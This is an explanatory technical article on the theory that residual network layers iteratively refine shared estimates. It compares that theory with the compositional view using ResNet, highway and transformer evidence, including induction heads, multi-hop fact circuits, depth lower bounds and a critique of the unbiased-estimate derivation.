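# Iterative estimation as an account of what residual layers compute

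## Residual layers and the question of what they compute

Iterative estimation is a theory of what the layers of a residual neural network do. In such a network, each layer adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. Nearly all current language models and many image classifiers have this form. According to the theory, a run of these layers gradually improves one shared estimate, whereas in the older picture of deep learning each layer builds new features out of the features below it. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed the theory for image networks in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it also describes language models.

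A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It computes in steps called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list that passes from one layer to the next is the hidden state. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the hidden state tracks. For example, one entry might increase when an image contains fur. A feature can correspond to a single entry, called a unit, or to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many entries.

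The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a language model, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the network, and each slope measures how fast the loss changes as that number changes. Training computes the slopes for the weights, working backwards from the last layer, and shifts the weights the opposite way. The same calculation gives a gradient for any hidden state, and moving the hidden state a little in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

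### One vector through three layers

Suppose the hidden state is x = (4, 1, −2) and a layer's learned function maps it to (1, 3, 0). The next layer's input depends on how the network combines these two vectors.

| Layer | Equation | Output | Output if the learned function returns zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | y = H(x) | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Residual block | y = x + F(x) | (5, 4, −2) | (4, 1, −2) |
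| Highway layer | y = H(x)T(x) + x(1 − T(x)) | (3.7, 2, −0.2) | (3.6, 0.5, −0.2) |

The plain layer discards the old vector, so later layers cannot recover anything H did not preserve. The residual block keeps the old vector and adds an update, F(x), to it. The highway layer has a second learned function, the gate T(x), which assigns each entry a number between 0 and 1. In the table, the gate values are (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), so the layer mostly copies the first entry, averages the old and new values of the second, and mostly replaces the third.

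The three kinds of layer are related algebraically. The highway output differs from x by T(x)(H(x) − x), here (−0.3, 1, 1.8), so a highway layer is a residual block with an update of that form, as Greff and colleagues point out. If a residual block learns the update F(x) = H(x) − x, here (−3, 2, 2), its output is (1, 3, 0), the same as the plain layer's. A residual block can therefore either adjust its input slightly or replace it with something else, and only a trained network can show which happens.

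### Why networks acquired skip connections

The path that carries x to the output unchanged is called a skip connection. It entered deep learning in 2015 to solve a training problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more errors than the 20-layer one, both on new images and on the images it had trained on. Overfitting, where a large network memorizes its training images and fails on new ones, would not explain the higher error on training images. The same thing happened with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

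This result is strange because appending layers that simply copy their input to the trained 18-layer network would give a deeper network exactly as good as the shallow one. Good weights for the deeper network therefore exist, but training failed to find them. He and colleagues suspected that copying is hard for a stack of nonlinear layers to learn. It is trivial for a residual block, since weights near zero give an update near zero. With skip connections, the deeper network did better than the shallower one. On ImageNet, the plain networks misclassified 27.9 percent of validation images at 18 layers and 28.5 percent at 34, while the residual networks misclassified 27.9 and 25.0 percent. A residual network of 1,202 layers still reached a training error below 0.1 percent on CIFAR-10, but it did worse on test images than one of 110 layers.

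It is less clear why plain networks fail than how to fix them. The usual explanation is that gradients shrink as they pass back through many layers, until the early layers receive almost no signal. He et al. thought this unlikely for their networks, which rescaled activations at every layer, and they checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem either, and they left its cause open.

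Highway layers preceded residual layers by seven months. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced them for the same purpose in *Highway Networks* (2015) and reported the experiments in the longer *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015). On handwritten digits, plain networks trained well at 10 and 20 layers and badly at 50 and 100. A 100-layer highway network did more than a hundred times better than a plain one of similar size. This worked because the gates started nearly closed, so every layer mostly copied its input at first.

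The ungated sum nevertheless won. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, altered the skip connections of a 110-layer network that had a test error of 6.61 percent on CIFAR-10. Halving both the skipped input and the update raised the error to 12.35 percent. Highway-style gates gave 8.70 percent at best, after a search for good starting values. Their analysis explains why an untouched path should help. If nothing but addition happens along it, the hidden state at a deep block L is the hidden state at any earlier block l plus all the updates in between:

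$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

Differentiating this sum gives the gradient of the loss E at the earlier block:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)\right)$$

The 1 is the skip connection. It carries the gradient at block L straight back to block l, however small the weights in between. In a plain network the corresponding expression is a product of many factors, and a product of small factors shrinks quickly. (The original ResNet applied a ReLU after each addition, so for it the sum is only approximate. The 2016 design moved the ReLU inside F.)

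### Stages in image networks

Addition needs two vectors of the same shape, and image networks change shape on the way through. Their hidden state is a grid, with a vector of numbers called channels at each position. In the 34-layer ImageNet network, the first three blocks work on a 56 × 56 grid with 64 channels. Four blocks follow at 28 × 28 with 128 channels, then six at 14 × 14 with 256, and three at 7 × 7 with 512. (Each block contains two layers, and one further layer at each end brings the total to 34.)

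A stage is a run of blocks with the same dimensions. Between stages, x and F(x) differ in dimensions, so the network either pads x with zeros or applies a learned projection to it. The formula for the running sum therefore holds strictly only within a stage. The boundaries between stages also matter to the theory, because Greff and colleagues propose that blocks refine a representation within a stage and that the projections between stages change it to a new level.

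### The transformer's residual stream

A transformer language model first turns each token of the text into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network of its own, processes each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as follows, with $h_l$ for the hidden state that enters layer l:

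$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Counted together, the two parts of a transformer layer form one residual block, whose update is $a_l + m_l$. Norm stands for normalization. The classic form subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which turns (4, 1, −2) into (1.22, 0, −1.22), then applies a learned scale and shift. Most current models use a variant that skips the subtraction.

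Here Norm comes before attention and the MLP, an arrangement called pre-normalization. Attention and the MLP receive the rescaled copy, while the skip connection carries the original (4, 1, −2) onward. The first transformers normalized after each addition, so they rescaled the whole accumulated sum twice per layer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that this older order produces large gradients near the output when training begins, so it needs a warm-up period of very small training steps. Without warm-up, a German–English translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with about 34 with warm-up. Pre-normalized models can train without it, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-normalization as the current standard.

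Because nothing but addition touches the main path, the final hidden state is the embedding plus every update:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more, multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues also observe that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no special role to single entries of the stream, so it is safer to think of a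 feature in a transformer as a direction.

The width of the stream never changes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 36 layers and a stream of 2,880 numbers per token, so each token's vector still has 2,880 entries after 72 additions, two per layer. The layers are not divided into stages with projections between them. If a transformer does pass from one level of representation to another, the architecture does not mark where. This is the main reason conclusions about image networks do not automatically carry over to transformers.

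*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes a newer design, Peri-LN, in which the model normalizes each part's output as well as its input but keeps the running sum. Other newer designs carry several streams side by side (four in two of the designs that *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares), so the single sum above no longer describes them exactly.

### Improving the old or making the new

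A residual block might improve an estimate already in the hidden state, or it might use what is there to compute a new feature. Suppose one direction in an image network represents fur, and its value after some block is 1. The next block might raise the value to 1.4 because the surrounding patches also look furry, which gives a better estimate of the same feature. Or it might combine fur with ears and a snout, and write "dog" into a previously empty direction. Both updates are additions to the running sum. Csordás and colleagues raise the same question about language models. Deeper models may compose more features into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or they may spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

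The sum holds by construction in every pre-normalized transformer, including one with random weights, but refinement is a claim about what the updates contain after training, and it could be false. It is easy to move from the sum to the theory without noticing the difference. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) derives the sum under the heading "The Residual Stream and Iterative Refinement" and goes on to teach that a transformer refines a representation step by step.

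Researchers have taken five positions on what the blocks do:

- On the composition view, each layer builds new features out of features computed by earlier layers.
- On the iterative estimation view, successive blocks refine estimates of the same features, so that a given unit or direction stands for the same feature before and after a block, a property called feature identity.
- On the gradient-step view, each update moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss.
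- On the ensemble view, a residual network behaves like a collection of many short, weakly dependent paths.
- On the smooth-dynamics view, layers are small steps along a continuous path, as in the numerical solution of a differential equation.

The composition view is the oldest; Greff and colleagues, who call it the representation view, trace it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work of 1962. It became harder to defend when researchers found that trained residual image networks lose little accuracy if almost any single block is deleted. Greff and colleagues responded with the estimation view, from which they also derived the residual and highway equations. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues proposed the gradient-step view in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) as a precise version of refinement. Refinement and the gradient-step view are still different claims, because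 a block could lower the loss by writing a new feature, and it could also sharpen an existing feature that doesn't affect the loss.

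## The view that each layer builds new features from earlier ones

The composition view comes from the study of vision. In this view, the first layers of an image network detect edges, later layers assemble edges into parts such as eyes and legs, and the last layers assemble parts into whole objects. Greff and colleagues cite *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) as the evidence for it. Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer convolutional network on ImageNet. Such a network slides small filters across the image, and the responses of one filter at all positions form a feature map. To find out what a map responded to, they picked one strong response, set every other response in that layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse back to the pixels. They repeated this for the nine strongest responses of each map they examined.

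Maps in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and color. Layer 3 had maps for textures, such as mesh patterns and printed text. Layer 4 had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole keyboards and dogs in varied poses. The photographs that most strongly activated one layer 5 map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of a photograph with a gray square. When the square hid a dog's face, activity in a layer 5 map dropped, and so did the probability of "pomeranian".

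This evidence is weaker for residual networks than it looks. Researchers have to judge by eye what a map responds to, and *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) raises this as a limitation of visualization in general. The pictures also don't show which earlier features a layer used. Finally, the network studied was a plain one, without skip connections. Deleting any one layer of VGG, another plain network, reduces its accuracy to chance.

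Kaiming He and colleagues applied this explanation to residual networks. They wrote that stacking layers can enrich the levels of features, and they credited a 28 percent relative improvement on COCO, an object detection benchmark, "solely" to their "extremely deep representations". In the same paper, they found that the learned updates were generally small, though one would expect large updates if each block replaced its input with something more abstract. Their deepest ImageNet network had 152 layers, and it is hard to identify that many levels of abstraction between an edge and a dog.

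The composition view can still hold if one layer does not have to equal one level of concepts. Greff and colleagues quote a standard textbook in which Goodfellow and others had already noted that computing a concept may take many more steps than there are levels of concepts. The remaining claim is that some layers use features written by earlier layers to compute new ones. Transformers allow a cleaner test of this claim, because researchers can sometimes trace a feature from the layer that writes it to the layer that reads it.

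### How an induction head works

If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once in a text, a language model will predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in small transformers to a pair of attention heads in different layers.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position in the text, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state. It scores the query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

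In the sequence A B C A, the right continuation is B. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes that earlier token's identity into the stream. The vector at position 2 then contains both "B" and "preceded by A". The second head, called the induction head, computes its query from the current token, its keys from the "preceded by" feature, and its values from the tokens themselves. In this example, a match scores 10 and anything else scores 0. Each attention weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials.

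| Position | Token | Feature written by the first head | Score for the query "A" | Weight | Weight if the first head is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | under 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.25 |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 | under 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 | under 0.0001 | 0.25 |

With the first head in place, the induction head copies B almost perfectly. Without the first head, every key is blank and all the scores are equal, so the induction head copies a mixture of half A, a quarter B and a quarter C.

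Changing the second head's weights would not fix this. The head could match "A" with the earlier "A" at position 1, but position 1 comes before "B" and holds no information about it. The head could also learn that particular tokens go together. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models doing this: after the fragment "R", a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and raises the probability of "alph". But that works only for pairs that appeared in training, whereas induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

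Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether the missing ingredient really is the previous token. They measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with two or more layers, in the same window in which induction heads appeared. One-layer models never made the jump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

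$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The blend weight σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. Blending directly gives an attention head information that an earlier layer would otherwise have to write. With this change, one-layer models did learn to use their context, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

A further experiment distinguishes output that later layers use as input from an early estimate of the answer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer trained on an in-context task to 99.99 percent accuracy. Researchers removed the first layer's head outputs from the final sum while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell only to 99.98 percent, so the first layer's output contributed almost nothing directly to the answer, though the second layer's induction heads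 depend on it. Earlier in training, the same first-layer heads had contributed directly to the prediction.

Induction heads matter in larger models too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences when the researchers silenced all their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model did badly but stayed above chance, and silencing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for the broader claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models.

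### Two facts in one pass

Composition can also involve facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized the sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then look up its capital.

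They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning, and traced which features raised which others on this prompt. "Dallas" features raised "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features raised features that promote naming a capital. The two paths met at features that promote the word "Austin". Because this graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model:

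- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left the "name a capital" features largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "name a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "Texas" and activating the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

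The third result is the most informative because "Texas" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model had to compute it. When another state replaced Texas, the later steps used that state instead. Replacements that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step path. They call such cases "existence proofs". Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

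Later work makes it less likely that the Dallas example was unrepresentative. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 questions of this kind, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated procedure found features for the intermediate step in 97 questions, and human review found them in two more. Doubling these features raised the probability of the correct answer, and removing them lowered it. However, all 100 questions were about capitals.

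*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) adds a step to the chain. The researchers showed a Canadian flag to a model that handles images and text, and asked it which administrative division contains the country's capital. Altering only the country features changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Across 40 such questions, altering the country features could change the final answer, and altering the capital features as well gave better control.

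Some failures also reflect the order of the layers. A model can know two facts and still wrongly answer a question that combines them. According to earlier work summarized in *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), the intermediate answer forms in early layers, but the second lookup begins much later, sometimes too late to succeed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes second-step failures on unfamiliar kinds of questions to a mismatch between the layers where a representation is available and the layers that use it for reasoning. If all layers did interchangeable work on the same features, this timing should matter much less.

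### Why some tasks need more than one layer

Theorists have asked whether a model needs to compose features or whether training just happens to find that solution. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give a short proof that a one-layer model cannot solve this task unless it is very large.

The proof starts from a puzzle about messages. Alice holds k bits, and Bob wants one of them. If Alice doesn't know which one he wants and Bob cannot ask, she must send at least k bits. Now let her bits be 1, 0, 1 and let Bob want the second. Write a marker before each bit, with "?" before the one Bob wants and 0 before the others, and add a final "?":

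$$0\ \ 1\ \ ?\ \ 0\ \ 0\ \ 1\ \ ?$$

The induction task is to output whatever followed the previous "?", which is 0, the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore summarize her bits' contribution to each head without knowing Bob's markers, by sending a weighted average of her values and the total of their weights. For h heads, vectors of m entries and p bits of precision per entry, her message takes about hmp bits. It must carry at least k bits, so hmp has to grow in proportion to the sequence length. The argument fails for two layers because, by the second layer, each of Alice's tokens may already include information about the marker before it. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and entries, with precision that grows logarithmically with the sequence length.

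Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to deeper models. Their task gives the model L lookup tables to follow in order:

$$i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell)$$

The task is a chain of table lookups. The first lookup uses only a starting value, and each later one uses the previous answer and one piece of a query. A proof shows that, for any fixed L, a model with L layers fails at this task unless its size grows as a power of the prompt length, while a model with L + 1 layers succeeds with a size that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that length.

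The number of dependent steps does not always match the number of layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) considers a task that repeats the induction lookup k times and solves it with about log₂ k + 2 layers. Sixteen lookups take 6 layers, and 1,024 take 12. Fewer layers are enough because positions can work in parallel. A position that stores where two lookups lead can read the record at that location to find where four lookups lead. Chen and colleagues block this shortcut by placing the query at the end of the prompt, where earlier positions cannot attend to it.

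These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, and they constrain real models only loosely. Chen and colleagues prove a minimum size of $n^{2^{-4L}}$ for a prompt of n tokens. For two layers and a million tokens, that is about 1.06, which any working model exceeds. Similarly, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer cannot compose two functions, but only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Dependent steps can also happen outside the layers. Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer model can follow the chain of tables if it writes out each intermediate answer as text.

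*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows a similar gap in the more familiar problem of depth-first search, which explores a network of N points by following each path to its end before backing up. A single attention layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to one position, while with two layers, each needs to deliver only about N log N bits.

### Composition alongside refinement

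Composition does occur in transformers, and some tasks require it in any model of reasonable size. How much of a model's work it accounts for is much less certain. Elhage and colleagues first concluded that most heads in their two-layer model without MLPs took no substantial part in composition. They later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of composition, and the corrected version showed more of it than they had thought. If the share is hard to establish in a model that small, traced examples from a large model cannot settle it. Csordás and colleagues instead intervened on whole layers.

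Finding a circuit does not rule out refinement. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, call the circuit hypothesis and the iterative inference hypothesis "non-competing". They studied transformers that classify rows of tables, and found that a simple classifier trained on one layer's hidden states worked better on the layers after it than on the layers before it. They infer that layers keep old features while adding new ones. Repetition and composition can also coexist. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that apply the same layers repeatedly relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

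The induction circuit fits both descriptions. When the second head raises the score of B, the model's prediction improves, as it would if the layers were refining an estimate. But the first head moved "preceded by A" to position 2 from another position and did not refine a feature already there. This update is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every update in a transformer refines an existing feature.

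## The view that blocks refine estimates of the same features

Greff and colleagues keep the idea that image networks build features in levels, but they assign one level to each stage instead of one to each layer. The first block of a stage produces a rough version of that level's features, and the other blocks improve it. If the first block of a stage detects simple shapes, the last block detects the same shapes more accurately. A 50-layer ResNet has 16 blocks, in stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3, so it would have about four levels of features instead of sixteen.

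One argument for this account is that replacing an input should be hard for a residual block to learn. To replace its input x with something new, H(x), the block has to learn the update H(x) − x, which contains an exact negative copy of x. He and colleagues added skip connections because they suspected that copying is hard for nonlinear layers, and negative copying should be at least as hard. If blocks usually had to erase their inputs, skip connections would make training harder, but in practice they make it easier, so blocks probably keep most of what they receive. Trained highway networks also suggest this, because most of their gates are nearly closed for any one input, and different gates open for different inputs.

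The account also explains why deleting a block from a trained ResNet usually does little damage. The next block still receives an estimate of the features it works on, though a slightly worse one.

Greff and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that later stages have more blocks because complex features need more rounds of refinement than simple ones. The last stage of the 50-layer ResNet they tested has only three blocks, the same number as the first.

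### A loop written out as layers

The theory's full name is unrolled iterative estimation. "Unrolled" comes from work on recurrent networks, which repeatedly apply the same function to their own hidden state. Unrolling such a network means drawing each repetition as a separate layer, so that the loop becomes a stack of layers.

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, had already described residual networks this way. They considered a recurrent network that adds a correction to its state at every step:

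$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1})$$

Unrolling this gives a residual network whose blocks all have the same weights. Liao and Poggio were interested in the brain. The main pathway for recognizing objects in the primate visual cortex has about half a dozen areas, while the deepest ResNet had 1,202 layers. If each area runs a loop, a few areas could do the work of many layers.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by forcing the blocks within a stage to share weights. The networks kept most of their accuracy with far fewer parameters. A recurrent network with two connected hidden states and shared weights did better than ResNets whose blocks had their own weights. The repeated steps still needed to differ in their batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. Accuracy fell when all steps used the same means and standard deviations, and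 recovered when each step had its own.

Liao and Poggio built these networks to apply the same weights repeatedly, so their experiments show that a network can do the task by repeating one computation, but not that an ordinary ResNet learns to do so. Greff and colleagues make a looser claim, in which each block has its own weights and can make its own kind of correction, as long as all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features.

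### Feature identity as an unbiased estimate

To make "the same features" precise, Greff and colleagues borrow the idea of an unbiased estimate from statistics. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero. Let $a_k$ be the value of one unit after block k of a stage, and let A be the value that the unit is converging to. Both depend on the image. The unit preserves feature identity if, averaged over images,

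$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0$$

for every block in the stage. Suppose A is 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four images. After the first block the unit's values are 3, 1, 1 and −1, so its errors are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which average to zero. After the second block its values are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The errors still average to zero, but they are half as large.

The residual equation follows in one step. If the condition holds after two successive blocks, subtracting one equation from the other removes A:

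$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - a_{k-1}] = 0$$

The difference between the two values is the update, so each block can keep the old value and add an update whose average over images is zero. In the example, the second block's updates are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Greff and colleagues conclude that a block with zero-mean updates can be said to maintain feature identity.

This conclusion is too strong, because a zero-mean update can replace a feature completely. For example, a unit could be 1 for images with fur and −1 for images without, and the next block could replace this value with 1 for images with wheels and −1 for images without.

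| Image | Before (fur) | Update | After (wheels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on grass | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Empty car | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Empty field | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The updates average to zero, but the unit is no longer related to fur. If A is the final value, the fur unit counts as an unbiased estimate of wheels, because its errors of 0, 2, −2 and 0 average to zero. The definition fails here because it averages over all images together. A stricter version would average separately over the images that share the same value of A. The fur unit would fail this version because it averages 0 on the two images with wheels, when it should average 1. The unit in the earlier example would pass, because it averages 2 on the images where A is 2 and 0 on the others.

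Batch normalization makes the average even less informative. Greff and colleagues call zero-mean updates a reasonable assumption, especially in networks that use batch normalization. In the 50-layer ResNet, each block's learned function ends with batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of every channel and then usually adds a learned constant. The mean of an update on the training images is therefore about equal to that constant, whatever feature the block has computed.

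### The highway gate as a weighted average

The same condition leads to the highway layer if the layer's new value, H, is a second estimate of A. The layer now has two unbiased estimates and has to combine them. In their appendix, Greff and colleagues look for the best combination of the form $q_0 + q_1 a + q_2 H$, where a is the old estimate. For the result to be unbiased whatever the average of A happens to be, $q_0$ must be zero and the two weights must sum to one. If T is the weight on the new estimate, the combination is

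$$(1 - T)\,a + T H$$

This is already the highway equation, and only the size of T remains to be chosen. Let $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ be the variances of the two errors (the averages of their squares), and let c be their covariance, which is positive when the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. The variance of the combined error is

$$(1-T)^2\sigma_a^2 + 2T(1-T)\,c + T^2\sigma_H^2$$

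and it is smallest when

$$T = \frac{\sigma_a^2 - c}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_H^2 - 2c}$$

Suppose the old estimate has an error variance of 4, the new one has an error variance of 1, and the errors are independent, so c = 0. Then T is 4/5, so the layer gives the old value a weight of 0.2 and the new value a weight of 0.8. The combined variance is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. This is lower than the variance of either estimate alone, so the old estimate is worth keeping even though it is much noisier.

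A highway network computes T by passing a number through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If the errors are independent, that number is the logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new one, or log 4 = 1.39 in the example. In their image experiments, Greff and colleagues started this number at −1, which gives T = 0.27. That amounts to assuming that each new estimate has 2.7 times the variance of the old one, which is sensible for layers that have not learned anything yet.

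Independent errors are unlikely in a real network, though, because the layer computes H from the old values. Suppose the new estimate retains 37.5 percent of the old error and adds some noise, so that its variance is still 1. The covariance is then 0.375 × 4 = 1.5, and the formula gives T = 2.5/2 = 1.25. The best weights are therefore −0.25 for the old value and 1.25 for the new one. The old value gets a negative weight because subtracting some of it cancels part of the shared error. These weights would give a combined variance of 0.875, but a gate between 0 and 1 cannot produce them. The best available setting is T = 1, which discards the old estimate and leaves a variance of 1. The best weights fall outside the gate's range whenever the covariance is larger than the smaller of the two variances. A residual block doesn't have this restriction, since its update can have any size and sign.

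The derivation also treats T as a fixed number, whereas a real gate changes with the input. Greff and colleagues argue that the combined estimate stays correct on average because the weights sum to one. That is true of a fixed gate but can fail when the gate varies. Suppose the old estimate is 1 too high on half the images and 1 too low on the other half, and the new estimate is exact. A gate that opens only when the old estimate is too high corrects the first half and leaves the second half alone, so the average error is −0.5. The derivation is a good reason to try the highway equation, but a trained highway network may not average estimates in this way.

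### Gated and ungated layers in practice

Both architectures follow from the theory, so Greff and colleagues compared them by training 50-layer residual and highway networks with about the same number of parameters on ImageNet. They measured top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes. The error was 7.17 percent for the residual network, 7.53 percent for the highway network, and 7.29 percent for a highway network with one extra ReLU per block.

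Greff and colleagues suggest a reason why He and colleagues had found that gates did considerable harm. The earlier gates took input from a single grid position, while the layer's main function took input from a wider area. In the new comparison, the gates took input from the same area as the main function, and the networks trained well without a search for good starting values.

Greff and colleagues also trained the residual and highway networks without batch normalization. Both fit the training images better than before but did worse on new ones, with top-5 errors of 9.40 percent for the residual network and 10.03 percent for the highway network. If refinement depended on batch normalization to keep the updates centered on zero, training should have become harder. They concluded that a built-in bias toward refinement does not easily explain the benefit of batch normalization.

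The difference between the two architectures was much larger in a language model from before transformers were widely used. This model builds a vector for each word from its letters, passes it through two highway layers, and feeds it to a recurrent network that predicts the next word. Greff and colleagues replaced the highway layers with several alternatives and trained each version on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 80 is equivalent to always choosing evenly among 80 words.

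| Layer | Equation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (one layer) | H(x) | 92.60 |
| Residual (four layers) | H(x) + x | 91.32 |
| Gate on the new value only | H(x)T(x) + x | 82.94 |
| Gate on the old value only | H(x) + x C(x) | 79.15 |
| Standard highway | H(x)T(x) + x(1 − T(x)) | 79.13 |
| Two separate gates | H(x)T(x) + x C(x) | 79.09 |

The residual version barely improved on a single plain layer, even with four layers, twice as many as the gated versions. Greff and colleagues infer that the model has to replace some features of a word and keep others, depending on factors such as the type of word. The three best versions can all shrink the old value, which supports this inference. However, the version that gates only the new value, leaving the old one unchanged, still achieved about two thirds of the improvement from residual to highway, so much of the benefit must come from controlling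 how much to add.

This result also doesn't clearly support refinement. Greff and colleagues say it fits, because a word's representation probably doesn't need to change completely. But replacing one feature when another is present is close to what the composition view describes.

### The test on a 50-layer ResNet

The theory predicts that the errors within a stage average to zero. Greff and colleagues checked this by running 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a trained 50-layer ResNet and recording the hidden state after every block. For each unit, they computed the mean and standard deviation of $a_k - A$ over the images, then averaged each over the hidden state.

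The mean error was close to zero in the first three stages. In the fourth, the earlier blocks seemed to underestimate the final values, which Greff and colleagues took as a sign of a weakness in the architecture. The standard deviation of the error fell from block to block within every stage, which they interpreted as the estimates converging.

Averaging the errors across units weakens the first result. Under the theory, each unit should be unbiased, but if one unit is always 1 too high and another always 1 too low, their average error is still zero.

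The second result depends on how Greff and colleagues measured A. They define it as the unknown value toward which a feature converges, but do not describe how they obtained it. If they used the unit's value after the last block of the stage, which is the natural choice, the errors have to shrink to zero by that block, whatever the blocks do.

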